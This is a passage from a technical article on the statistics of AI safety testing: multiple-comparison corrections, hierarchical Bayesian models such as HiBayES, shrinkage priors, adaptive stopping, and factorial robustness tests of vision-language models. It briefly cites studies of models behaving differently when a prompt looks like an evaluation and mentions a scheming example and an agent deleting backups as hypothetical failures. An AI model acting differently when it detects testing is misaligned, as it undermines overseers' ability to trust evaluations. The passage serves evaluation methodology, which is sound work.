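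When tests overlap, the threshold set from the maximum statistic can be lower than the Bonferroni threshold. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain imaging paper, explains that this method works because a false detection occurs exactly when the largest statistic passes the threshold, and because each artificial dataset preserves the relations between the tests. Rahul and colleagues' 738 pairs overlap heavily because each label appears in many of them.

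A guarantee is *strong* if it holds for any mixture of real and absent effects, and *weak* if it holds only when no effects are real. *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* makes this distinction and gives Bonferroni as an example of strong control. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the chance of any false detection only in the weak sense. When some effects are real, it allows false detections as long as they are a small share of all detections.

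All four methods require a decision about which tests to group together. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of how cues in prompts affect refusals, applies Holm's method separately to 24 tests on harmful prompts and 24 on benign ones. Each group has a 5% chance of a false detection, so the chance of at least one across both groups can be almost 10%. Unreported tests also count toward the number to correct for. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for all 36 comparisons between nine models even when it highlights only the eight between neighbors in the ranking.

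### What 385 tests cost

An experiment with ten two-level factors has 10 main effects, 45 two-way interactions, 120 three-way interactions and 210 four-way interactions, or 385 effects in total. Testing each at the 5% level gives about 19 false detections if none is real.

The Bonferroni correction raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to 3.83 standard errors. The minimum detectable effect rises from 2.80 to 4.67 standard errors, so detecting an effect of the same size requires $(4.67/2.80)^2$, or about 2.8, times as large a sample.

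| Number of tests | Threshold in standard errors | Sample size compared with one test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 1.7 |
| 385 (up to order four) | 3.83 | 2.8 |
| 1,023 (all orders) | 4.06 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.56 | 3.7 |

Correcting for even 10,000 tests raises the number of failures needed by less than increasing the interaction's order by one, which quadruples it. When both apply, their effects multiply. Detecting a twofold three-way interaction takes 1,046 failures in a single test and about 2,900 when it is one of 385 tests.

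These figures assume normally distributed estimates, an assumption that is least reliable at the extreme thresholds required by corrections for multiple testing. An exact calculation is possible when the two conditions being compared have equal numbers of runs. If all $k$ failures occur under one condition, the two-sided P value is about $2 \times (1/2)^k$. Six failures against none are therefore significant in a single test, but Bonferroni's correction for 385 tests raises the requirement to 14 against none.

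### When false alarms are better than misses

Suppose 5 of the 385 effects are real and each is 2.8 standard errors from zero. Without a correction, the team will detect four of them on average, along with 19 false positives. With Bonferroni's correction, power falls from 80% to 15%, so the team will usually detect at most one real effect and almost never get a false positive. Skipping the correction therefore adds about six false positives for each additional real effect detected.

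Whether this is a good trade depends on what follows a detection. If a detection only leads to more runs, and a missed interaction could mean an agent deleting backups after release, a miss is likely to do far more harm than six unnecessary checks, so a tester should prefer false alarms to misses. If a detection leads directly to a published finding or an expensive change to the model, the stricter methods make more sense.

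Benjamini–Hochberg is a less strict correction than Bonferroni. If it detects about 20 of the 385 effects, the threshold for the least significant of them is $P = 0.0026$ rather than Bonferroni's 0.00013, and the required sample is 1.9 times that of a single test instead of 2.8 times. Rahul and colleagues tried both corrections on continuous trait scores, with a separate regression for each score. Switching from Bonferroni to Benjamini–Hochberg raised the share of planted interactions found from 78% to 89% but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 93% to 64%.

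That is much worse than the 95% one might expect. The regression's classical standard errors were probably part of the problem. With them, the regression produced false detections in 36% of datasets without interactions, even after Bonferroni's correction, which cannot fix incorrect P values. With standard errors that allow for unequal noise, the rate was 9%.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can make the claim that failures are low-order seem more rigorous than it is. Corrections reduce false positives, but the danger for this claim is missing a real interaction. In the example above, a team that finds no significant three-way or four-way interactions after Bonferroni's correction had only a 15% chance of detecting any particular interaction of that size.

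### Testing a whole order at once

A team that only wants to know whether three-way interactions exist can test all 120 together. It divides each estimate by its standard error and adds up the squares:

$$Q = \sum_{j=1}^{120} \left(\frac{\hat L_j}{SE_j}\right)^2.$$

If no three-way interaction exists and the estimates are independent and roughly normal, $Q$ averages 120 and exceeds 146.6 in 5% of experiments. The comparison model must include all main effects and two-way interactions, because otherwise these could be mistaken for three-way interactions. When failures are rare, simulating data from that model gives a more reliable threshold than 146.6.

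The joint test works best when many interactions are real but small. If 20 of the 120 interactions are real and each is 1.5 standard errors from zero, $Q$ is significant in about 80% of experiments, while separate tests with Bonferroni's correction detect at least one of the 20 in only about 35%. If just one interaction is real, the joint test needs about 2.3 times as much data as the separate tests, because the noise in the other 119 estimates obscures the effect.

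A significant result shows that at least one three-way interaction exists but doesn't identify which one. PERMANOVA has the same limitation for pairs. A team can then test the individual interactions. *A two-step hierarchical hypothesis set testing framework* takes a similar approach with gene expression data, first testing each gene's hypotheses as a set and then testing them separately for the genes that pass.

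### Confirming candidates on fresh runs

A team can screen all 385 tests at the 5% level without correction, then test the candidates again on new runs. If few effects are real, about 20 will pass, most of them false positives, and the second stage only has to correct for those 20.

Screening first doesn't save runs by itself. For 80% power overall, each stage needs about 89% power. The two stages together then need about 3.6 times the sample of a single test, compared with 2.8 times for testing everything once with Bonferroni's correction. The second stage needs new runs because the candidates passed screening partly by chance, so reusing the screening runs would make their estimates too large and their P values invalid.

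Fresh runs also give estimates without this exaggeration, and because the error guarantee depends only on the second stage, the team can choose candidates by any method. The team can also design the second stage to suit the candidates, as Rahul and colleagues did with caste and class. If it uses scenarios where failures are three times as common, the total sample falls to about 2.1 times that of a single test, although the result then applies only to such scenarios.

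The greatest risk is in how the team selects candidates. A common shortcut is to look for main effects first, then test interactions only among the factors that have them. This relies on *strong heredity*, the assumption that factors interact only if each also has a main effect. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), a method for choosing experimental runs, includes this assumption in its model. But *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) cites evidence, mainly from industrial experiments, that the assumption can fail.

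Screening factors by their main effects at the 5% level would have missed the cancer study's main result, an interaction between treatment type and wording. The main effect of treatment type, calculated from the published counts, was only 1.5 standard errors from zero (P = .12), so the researchers would have dropped that factor and never tested the interaction.

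## Hierarchical models in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations

A hierarchical model estimates all the effects together, whereas a significance test classifies each interaction as detected or not. The model pulls each estimate towards a common value, and it pulls noisy estimates more than precise ones. This *shrinkage* comes from *partial pooling*, which uses data from each group to help estimate the effects in related groups.

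*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sets out a framework for analyzing language model tests with hierarchical models. These models can give usable estimates for cells with hardly any failures, but the estimates depend heavily on how much the analyst expects the effects to vary.

### What HiBayES analyzes

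The first of their two datasets contains the answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks, each with 257 to 3,498 questions. The statistical model is a multilevel logistic regression. Each benchmark's log odds of a correct answer vary around a value for its domain (coding or reasoning), and the domain's value varies around one for the language model. A poor result on one coding benchmark therefore lowers the estimate for the other.

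At each level, a standard deviation σ describes how much the values vary. Analysts estimate σ from the data and a *prior*, a probability distribution that represents what they assume beforehand. Luettgau and colleagues mostly use a half-normal prior (the positive half of a bell curve) with a scale of 0.1 for σ. This gives a 95% probability that σ is below 0.2, so a benchmark's odds would typically differ from its domain's odds by a factor of 1.2 or less.

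Thousands of answers can outweigh such a prior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions correctly, a difference of 1.8 in log odds, and the hierarchical model reproduced both percentages.

The second dataset comes from GAIA, an agent benchmark with 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Four language models attempted each task about ten times per setting, for a total of 11,650 attempts. Most tasks were solved either every time or never, so repeats were strongly correlated. Luettgau and colleagues therefore also fitted a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. This model was estimated to predict new data more accurately than a binomial model without this extra variation.

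### Few data on small samples

Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and the UK AI Security Institute's summary of *HiBayES* also presents small datasets as the method's main use. But the examples don't test this recommendation. The comparisons with t-tests use the large first dataset, where both methods find that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ on the same two benchmarks. The GAIA analysis compares hierarchical models only with each other. Simulated data with known effects would show which method makes smaller errors, but neither analysis uses any.

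Luettgau and colleagues also point out that the hierarchical intervals are wider than the conventional error bars, but they compare 95% intervals with error bars of one standard error, which are about half as wide by definition. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ordinary binomial formula gives 95% intervals of 44–50% for coding and 83–85% for reasoning, almost identical to the hierarchical ones.

They conclude that two performances are equivalent if the narrower interval lies completely inside the wider one, which would be risky with rare failures. Suppose one cell has 50 failures in 1,000 runs and another has none in 20. With a flat prior, the 95% intervals are about 4% to 6.5% and 0% to 13%. Under this rule, the cells would count as equivalent, although the second could have a failure rate of zero or twice that of the first. Having less data makes this result more likely, but it makes an equivalence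 test with limits set in advance harder to pass.

HiBayES doesn't test any interaction directly. Its GAIA analysis comes closest, estimating how much extra reasoning effort helps each language model at each difficulty level. More effort helped o3-mini at every level but had no clear effect on o1 for hard tasks. This suggests an interaction, but none of the statistical models compared holds the effect of effort constant across language models and difficulty levels, so the comparison can't show whether the effect really varies.

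The analysis also reports effects of reasoning effort for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, with intervals that include zero. Both models ran only without extra reasoning, so the data can't show how effort would affect them. Their estimates are near zero because the prior is centered there. A rarely tested interaction can look absent for the same reason.

### A separate spread for each interaction order

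The same approach can describe interactions. The log odds of failure in each cell are a sum of effects, and all effects of the same order share a normal distribution. For cell $c$ with failure probability $p_c$,

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = \beta_0 + \sum_S x_S(c)\,\beta_S, \qquad \beta_S \sim N(0,\ \sigma_{k}^2),$$

where $S$ is a set of $k$ factors. If each factor has levels coded −½ and +½, $x_S(c)$ is the product of the codes of the factors in $S$. The coefficient $\beta_S$ is then the interaction contrast in log odds, averaged over the settings of the other factors. A team could fit this with the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software, which accepts custom models.

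If $\sigma_3$ is close to zero, three-way interactions hardly matter. If it is 0.5, about a third of them change a ratio of odds ratios by more than a factor of 1.65 in either direction. The claim that failures are low-order therefore means that $\sigma_3$, $\sigma_4$ and so on are small.

For a known σ and an estimate with standard error $SE$, the model keeps the share

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + SE^2}$$

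of the estimate. Suppose an interaction is estimated at 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2. If σ = 0.1, the model keeps a fifth of it and reports 0.10. If σ = 0.5, it keeps 86% and reports 0.43. As ratios of odds ratios, an observed 1.65 becomes 1.11 or 1.54.

Standard errors double with each order, so shrinkage increases with order even if effects of all orders vary equally. The table uses the earlier example of six two-level factors, 6,400 runs and 192 expected failures, and assumes σ is 0.5 for every order. The fourth column shows the model's typical estimate for an effect that really doubles the odds, or the ratio of odds ratios.

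| Order | Standard error | Share kept | A true ratio of 2 becomes | Smallest detectable σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 92% | 1.90 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 75% | 1.68 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 43% | 1.35 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 16% | 1.12 | 1.38 |

The effects are all the same size, and only the precision of the estimates changes as the order rises. Someone who saw only the fourth column would wrongly conclude that the effects shrink.

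### How much the data reveal about the spread

The last column of the table shows how large $\sigma_k$ must be for the data to distinguish it from zero with 80% power. The squared estimates of the order-$k$ interactions average $\sigma_k^2 + SE^2$ in expectation, so subtracting $SE^2$ gives an estimate of $\sigma_k^2$. With six factors, there are 20 three-way interactions, and $SE^2$ is 0.33. If $\sigma_3$ is 0.5, the average should be about 0.58, but it would vary by about 0.18 from one experiment to the next. The estimate of $\sigma_3^2$ would then be about 0.25 with the same variation, which is weak evidence that $\sigma_3$ is above zero.

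The prior therefore has a large influence on the *posterior*, the distribution that combines the prior with the data. Suppose the average is exactly 0.58. By numerical integration, a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 gives $\sigma_3$ a posterior mean of 0.10, up from a prior mean of 0.08. With a scale of 0.5, the mean rises from 0.40 to 0.43. An analyst using the smaller scale would conclude that three-way interactions are negligible, while one using the larger scale would conclude from the same 192 failures that they are substantial. Luettgau and colleagues use both scales, for different parts of their GAIA model.

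More factors would help because they provide more interactions from which to estimate each $\sigma$. But this assumes that interactions of the same order are similar in size. If nineteen three-way interactions were negligible and one made an agent delete backups, the estimate of $\sigma_3$ would be modest, and the model would shrink the important interaction along with the rest.

### Many small interactions or one large one

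Other priors handle a single large interaction better than a normal prior, which shrinks every estimate by the same proportion. A *spike-and-slab* prior assigns each effect a probability of being active. Inactive effects are at or near zero (the spike), and active ones come from a wide distribution (the slab). A *horseshoe* prior gives each effect its own spread, which is usually tiny but occasionally very large. The *lasso* is a penalty and does not fully model uncertainty. When the estimates are independent, it moves each one towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to exactly zero.

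The next table shows what each method does to three estimates, each with a standard error of 0.2. In every row except the second, the settings are chosen so that an estimate of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.1.

| Method | Estimate of 0.1 | Estimate of 0.5 | Estimate of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Normal, σ = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 1.29 |
| Lasso, moving estimates by 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
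| Horseshoe, overall scale 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.44 |
| Spike-and-slab, 5% active, slab SD 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.44 |

The normal prior with σ = 0.1 reduces the ratio from 4.5 to 1.35, even though the estimate is 7.5 standard errors from zero. The horseshoe and spike-and-slab priors barely change the ratio. The lasso falls in between because it subtracts the same amount from large and medium estimates.

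Sparse methods such as these have the opposite weakness when many small interactions add up. If 20 three-way interactions of 0.1 each push the same cell towards failure, together they raise its log odds by 20 × 0.1/8 = 0.25, which increases the odds by 28%. The lasso would remove all 20 interactions, while the normal prior with σ = 0.5 would keep most of the increase.

None of these methods is ideal for a failure that occurs in only one cell, as in the scheming example, because such a failure makes effects of every order nonzero. They also don't help much with medium-sized estimates. If the standard error is 0.58, as for the three-way interactions above, the log of even a true ratio of 3 is less than two standard errors from zero, and a sparse prior will usually shrink the estimate almost to zero.

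### Failures that a heredity rule excludes

*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* combines a spike-and-slab prior with the strong heredity assumption. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are 1 for factors with active main effects and 0 otherwise, the probability that their interaction is active is

$$P(z_{ij}=1) = \pi\, z_i z_j,$$

where π is the chance that an allowed interaction is active. In one of its tests, each factor has a 20% chance of being active and π is 50%, which gives each interaction a prior probability of 2%. Whenever either main effect is inactive, the probability is zero.

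Suppose an agent schedules backups, and the user and the server each write dates in either the American or the European order. The agent deletes the wrong backup in 0.1% of runs when the two formats match and in 1% when they differ. The average failure rate is 0.55% for either user format and for either server format, so both main effects are zero. The interaction is very large, because changing the user's format multiplies the odds of failure by about 10 with one server format and divides them by about 10 with the other. A strict heredity rule would exclude this interaction before the first run.

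The model in *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* could still include an interaction between two factors with almost no main effects, if the data were strong enough, by classifying both main effects as active and estimating them as almost zero. But the method also chooses which runs to make. It tends to look for main effects first and then test pairs of the factors that have them, so it may never collect those data. The model has no three-way interactions, and it assumes a continuous outcome with normal noise rather than pass or fail.

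Its published tests provide little evidence that it handles excluded interactions well. They draw the true effects from the model's own prior, so nearly every interaction follows the rule. One additional test simulates data without the rule and shows no loss of accuracy, but it measures accuracy only for main effects (the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, is 0.278 compared with 0.276). Even when the rule holds, the 95% intervals for active interactions contain the true value only about 75% of the time.

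A less restrictive prior could give interactions without main effects a lower probability instead of zero. A safety test with this prior would still favor the more plausible candidates, which is the main benefit of heredity, without ruling out any combination in advance.

### What shrinkage gains and what it can hide

Shrinkage reduces the average error if the assumed spread is right. Suppose the analyst correctly assumes that interactions vary with σ = 0.1, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2. Shrinkage then reduces the average squared error from 0.04 to 0.008. But if the true σ is 0.5 and the analyst still assumes 0.1, the average squared error rises to 0.16, four times as high as without shrinkage.

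Shrinkage also prevents false alarms. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The prior takes the place of the correction, and its strictness depends on the assumed spread, σ. With σ = 0.1 and a standard error of 0.2, an estimate must be 4.4 standard errors from zero before its 95% interval excludes zero. Noise alone would produce such an estimate about once in 85,000 tests. This threshold is stricter than Bonferroni's correction for 385 tests (3.8 standard errors), and it leaves only 6% power for an effect that a single ordinary test would detect with 80% power. Raising σ to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 2.1 standard errors.

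This protection also requires the rest of the model to be correct. MAIHDA, the multilevel model used in the search for interactions between identity labels, made false detections in 97% of the artificial datasets with rounded answers.

The third benefit is a finite estimate for every cell, including those without failures. Like Firth's method, a prior in effect adds imaginary runs to the data. Suppose an experiment has 16 cells with 100 runs each, and the only failures are five in one cell. The overall failure rate is 5/1,600, or 0.31%. A beta prior centered on that rate and worth $M$ runs adds $M$ imaginary runs with that failure rate to each cell:

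$$\hat p = \frac{\text{failures} + 0.0031\,M}{100 + M}.$$

| | Prior worth 100 runs | Prior worth 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the cell with 5 failures | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Probability that its rate exceeds 1% | 96% | 15% |
| Estimate for a cell with no failures | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| Probability that its rate exceeds 1% | 2% | 0.1% |

If an operator expected 10,000 runs under the dangerous combination, the weaker prior would lead them to prepare for about 270 deleted backups and the stronger one for 74. At the observed rate of 5%, 500 backups would be deleted.

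The argument against shrinkage in safety work is that the goal is to find the one cell of 16 that makes the agent unsafe to release, rather than to keep average error low, and shrinkage changes that cell's estimate most. Some shrinkage is still reasonable because the worst of 16 noisy results is usually partly bad luck, but choosing $M$ is difficult.

### Checks before trusting the smaller estimate

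A team can start by repeating the analysis with several priors, including one that allows large high-order interactions. If the conclusion changes with the prior, as it does in the table, the data have not settled the question.

The data may still favor one of the priors. With the average rate fixed at 0.31%, the observed counts are about 90 times as probable under the prior worth 100 runs as under the one worth 1,000, so the estimate of 0.7% relies on a prior that fits the data poorly. That estimate also makes the cell's result very unlikely, since a true rate of 0.7% would produce five or more failures in 100 runs in only about one in a thousand experiments. If the whole experiment had produced a single failure, the two priors would fit almost equally well (the stronger one better by a factor of 1.4), and choosing between them would require judgment.

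Some researchers compare statistical models by how well they predict observations left out of the fit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial that compared help from a language model with help from the internet alone, used this method to choose a model that pools information across five tasks. The method is a good check on average accuracy, but when failures are rare, most left-out runs are successes from safe cells. A model can predict those well while underestimating the failure rate in the dangerous cell.

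The team should also report the probability that each cell's failure rate exceeds a limit, as in the table, because an estimate below the limit can still leave a serious chance that the true rate is above it. With the stronger prior, the estimate of 0.7% is below a limit of 1%, but the 15% chance of exceeding that limit may be unacceptable.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports such a probability for the interaction between presenting a prompt as an evaluation and instruction tuning. For harmful outputs, the interaction was −1.15 in log odds, with a 99.98% probability of being below zero. The paper notes that its approximation underestimates the tails of the distribution in small samples. These probabilities are calculated from the tails, so a team with few failures should use a slower simulation method instead.

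More runs of the suspicious cell would distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 0.7% better than any prior could. In 300 further runs, the team would expect 15 failures at the higher rate and about two at the lower. The probability of seven or more failures would be above 99% if the rate were 5% and below 1% if it were 0.7%.

### Choosing where to run more

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes *optstop*, a UK AI Security Institute tool that automates this choice. It stops testing an item or a group of items once the interval for its success rate is narrow enough, or once further runs have almost stopped narrowing it, so that the team can use the remaining runs elsewhere. Pilditch recommends defining the groups by all the factors the experimenter varies, which in a factorial experiment means one group per cell. In nine trials, the tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned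 runs with little change in the scores.

Rare events are a problem for such a rule because a cell with no events quickly gets a narrow interval. With a flat prior and independent runs, a 97% interval is less than 5 percentage points wide after about 70 runs without an event. Pilditch therefore multiplies the width by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%, which raises the number of runs needed to about 350. An event with a probability of 0.1% still has a 70% chance of not occurring in 350 runs. The nine trials didn't test this safeguard because the lowest rate was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately.

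The extra caution applies only to rates near zero, not to those near 100%, so a team looking for rare failures needs to record a failure as 1 and safe behavior as 0. With the opposite coding, an agent that behaves safely in 99.9% of runs would get no additional testing.

Pilditch also warns that shrinkage can make the intervals too narrow near 0% and 100%. In a simulation with moderate differences between items, the hierarchical model's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. A rule that stops testing a cell once its interval is narrow enough can stop too early because the prior narrowed the interval.

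Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, measured how much a hierarchy helps. Their method estimates a coding agent's score on a whole benchmark after running 10% of the tasks. It groups tasks on which earlier agents had identical results and assumes that the new agent has the same, uncertain success rate on every task in a group. Across four benchmarks, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 1.81 without the uncertainty about group rates. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.01 to 0.30 points, includes zero.

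Almost all of the gain came from the benchmark with the largest groups, averaging about eight tasks each, where the error fell from 1.33 to 0.72 points. On two of the other three benchmarks, the error was slightly lower without the uncertainty. Choosing tasks adaptively mattered much more, since choosing them at random raised the average error to 3.09 points.

The hierarchy also affected which tasks the method selected. On the benchmark with the largest groups, 41% of the tasks had not been solved by any earlier agent, but new agents solved about 1.8% of them. The full method used 13.2% of its runs on these tasks, compared with 0.2% when it treated the group rates as known. On the other three benchmarks, even the full method used less than 0.3% of its runs on such tasks, although new agents solved between 0.7% and 2.1% of them.

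This makes sense for estimating an average score, because tasks that are almost never solved hardly affect it. In a search for dangerous combinations, the equivalent would be to stop testing cells that have never failed. A team can prevent this by setting a minimum number of runs for every cell before the adaptive method starts, such as 299, which is usually enough to see at least one failure if the failure rate is 1%.

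## Image and text changes that fail only together

Passing a test suite doesn't show how a model would do on the combinations the suite skipped. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) ran those combinations too, for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They took 1,500 questions and changed each image in 20 ways, using blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast at four strengths each. They also changed the text in 20 ways, using typos, neighboring-key errors, swaps of similar characters, irregular spacing and punctuation, and random capitals, also at four strengths each.

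Pairing every image change with every text change gives 400 joint conditions. The 40 single changes and the original question bring the total to 441 conditions per question. Four models answered once in each condition, producing 2.6 million responses. Another language model graded any answer that didn't match a reference answer exactly. The text changes were mild, and two annotators who checked 300 altered questions found the meaning intact in all of them.

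In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the image was slightly blurred, and also when the text contained errors typical of scanning software, such as a 3 in place of an e. With both changes together, it answered "Brown". The model answered this question correctly under all 40 single changes and all 25 of the strongest joint conditions (one for each pair of image and text change types), but it failed under four weaker combinations of blur and character errors.

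### Few failures, many affected questions

In the main results below for the two Qwen models, a question counts as affected if the model fails at least one of its 400 joint conditions.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions passed in original form and with all 40 single changes | 540 | 658 |
| Share of their joint conditions that failed | 0.51% | 0.42% |
| Affected questions | 155 (28.7%) | 170 (25.8%) |
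| Questions that also passed the 25 strongest combinations | 448 | 551 |
| Of these, questions that failed elsewhere | 63 (14.1%) | 63 (11.4%) |

More than a quarter of the questions that passed every single-change test failed at least one combination of image and text changes, although about 99.5% of their combinations passed. The share was 21% for LLaVA and 61% for BLIP-2, but BLIP-2 passed every single-change test on only 145 questions.

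Testing only the strongest combinations missed many failures because a stronger change doesn't include the weaker ones. Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a strong typo setting may alter different words from a weak one. Of the affected questions that the 25 strongest tests missed for Qwen2.5-VL, more than half failed with the image change at full strength and the text change one level below it. Even with all 100 combinations of equal strength tested, 7% to 8% of the accepted questions failed on other combinations.

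### Additive on average, joint within a question

These failures barely show in the average accuracy. Over all 1,500 questions, Qwen2.5-VL answered 71.47% correctly in their original form, 69.38% with a single change and 67.28% with two. A single change lowers accuracy by 2.09 percentage points on average, so two additive changes should lower it by 4.18 points to 67.29%, which is 0.01 points above the observed figure. The same calculation exactly matches Qwen3-VL's accuracy of 72.96% with two changes and is within 0.1 points for the other two models. In log odds, the interaction contrast calculated from these averages is below 0.01 for all four models.

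An invented example with ten questions shows how both findings can be true.

| Question | No change | Image change | Text change | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| B | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Eight others | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Failure rate | 0% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The model fails question B only when both the image and text changes are present, which gives B an interaction contrast of +1. It fails question A when either change is present alone and when both are, which gives A a contrast of −1. The two contrasts cancel, so the failure rates add up exactly and the average interaction in percentage points is zero. That average hides the joint failure on B.

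A larger sample of questions like these would only make the estimate of zero more precise. The order of an interaction averaged over scenarios can therefore be lower than its order within one of them. The average is enough to forecast how many answers will be wrong when users send blurry photographs and mistyped questions, but not to determine whether a request that passed a company's tests would fail when the image and text changes are combined.

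Much of the evidence that low-order tests predict high-order results concerns averages. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (*TestifAI*, 2026) tested image and text classifiers with one or two changes at a time, then trained a second model to predict their accuracy with three or four. They report an aggregate error of less than 7%. Each accuracy figure covers at least 1,000 inputs, and the second model is trained only on the settings of the changes and whether each answer was correct, so it can't predict which inputs will fail. Its error also reached about 11 percentage points for the most severe combinations of three changes, far more than the failure rates of interest here. Arif and colleagues warn that the method may be inaccurate for a model whose high-order effects don't appear in tests of one or two changes, and they suggest running some tests with three changes.

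### When two harmless changes add up

An image change and a text change can cause a failure only together even if neither alters the other's effect on the model's scores. Suppose a model scores the correct answer 3 points above a wrong one, and each change reduces this margin by 2. Either change alone leaves a margin of 1, so the model still answers correctly. Both together bring the margin to −1, and the model fails. The pass/fail result then shows an interaction even though the effects on the margin are additive, just as rounding created interactions between identity labels in questionnaire answers.

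In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected joint failures in which the model passed with each change alone, then added the two separate effects on the margin. In 83.5% of 84,768 failures, this sum was enough to predict the wrong answer. In the other 16.5%, the sum still favored the correct answer, so the failure also needed an interaction between the scores. Typically, the two changes together reduced the margin slightly less than the sum of their separate effects.

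*Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) reports that when models had to locate objects in images, changing both the image and the text sometimes caused at least as many failures as changing only one, with smaller changes to each. Small additive effects would also explain this result.

Wan and Wang didn't analyze the models' scores, so their results can't distinguish the two kinds of failure. If the proportions in *VLTest* carried over, most of their affected questions would have an interaction of order two in the pass/fail results but almost no such interaction in the scores. Anyone reporting an interaction's order therefore has to state whether it applies to averages or single scenarios, and on which scale.

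### Four hundred chances to fail

The affected share could also be high simply because each question has so many chances to fail. Suppose a model fails at random in 0.1% of runs, whatever the image and text. The probability of at least one failure in 400 runs is

$$1 - 0.999^{400} = 33\%.$$

The same question has a 96% chance of passing the 41 earlier tests. About a third of the accepted questions would then seem to fail only when the changes are combined, even though the changes had no effect.

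The failures Wan and Wang report are too concentrated in particular questions to be explained by a uniform random failure rate. A uniform rate of about 0.085% would match the share of questions on which Qwen2.5-VL had at least one joint failure. By calculation, that rate would produce about 183 failures among the 540 questions, but the model had 1,111. It would also make 4.6% of the questions fail under two or more joint conditions, but 21.9% did.

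Random failures could still be common on a few fragile questions. The average affected question failed about seven of its 400 joint conditions, or 1.8%. If a question failed at random in 1.8% of runs, it would pass the first 41 tests nearly half the time and then almost certainly fail at least one of the next 400. This would produce the same concentration of failures without any joint effect.

To check this, Wan and Wang ran every failed joint condition of the Qwen models once more, along with an equal number of passing conditions from the same questions.

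| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that recurred | 998 of 1,111 (89.8%) | 993 of 1,098 (90.4%) |
| Passing conditions that now failed | 3 of 1,111 (0.3%) | 7 of 1,098 (0.6%) |
| Affected questions with a recurring failure | 151 of 155 | 161 of 170 |

If the failures had been random draws in fragile questions, both groups would have failed at a similar rate, around 2%. The difference between 90% and less than 1% shows that most failures are specific to particular combinations of image and text. Wan and Wang also reran the original questions and the single changes. The affected shares are still 27.4% and 23.9% if we count only questions where the joint failure recurred and the original form and single changes passed again.

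The second run used a batch size of one instead of the original four or six. This is a better test than an exact repeat, which might only reproduce the same rounding, as it did for Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty. The effect of batch size is hard to predict. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a Qwen3-8B model's answer to one prompt changed at the 58th token in a batch of eight copies but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128. Most of Wan and Wang's failures still occurred after the batch size changed. A team can remove most of this variation by running the model with 32-bit numbers, which *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found to make outputs nearly identical across hardware and batch sizes.

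### What one more run leaves open

Repeating each failure once gives a good estimate of the average recurrence rate but little information about any single input. An average of 90% could mean that every failed input had a 90% chance of failing again, or that four-fifths of them always failed and the rest failed half the time. More repeats would distinguish these cases. For two commercial models, Duan and colleagues ran each candidate five more times and kept it only if at least three of the runs failed.

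That rule works for stable errors but discards rare random ones, since an input that fails in 10% of runs would meet it less than 1% of the time. Software testers have the same problem with *flaky* tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged code. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) notes that reruns miss the rarest failures, so testers wrongly label those tests as stable.

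Wan and Wang didn't repeat any joint conditions for the 385 and 488 questions that had no joint failure. If 0.05% of passing conditions failed when repeated, a complete second run would produce a new failure in about 18% of these questions. The true flip rate for these questions is unknown, because Wan and Wang repeated passing conditions only from affected questions, which are probably more fragile. The share of affected questions could therefore be higher in a complete second run.

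Repeats also can't show that a question is safe from single changes. Each question had 400 joint conditions but only 40 single ones, so a fragile question had ten times as many chances to fail jointly. In the example with the answer "Black", a particular blur and set of character errors cause a failure only together, but some other typo might have caused one on its own. A fairer comparison would test each question with as many different single changes as joint ones.

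Repeats don't remove grading errors either, so Wan and Wang reviewed 71 failures from questions with only one failed joint condition, where a single grading mistake would change the result. They upheld 63 (89%) under the original labels and 57 (80%) after settling disputes over synonyms, reference answers and format. Without the questions with a single failure, the affected shares would still be 21.9% and 20.4%. But the review didn't cover questions with several failures.

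### Finding failures with 25 joint tests

Few teams can run all 400 combinations for every question. Wan and Wang used their complete results to compare ways of choosing 25 combinations to run. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method found.

| Choice of tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Order learned from the other three models | 80.0% | 80.2% |
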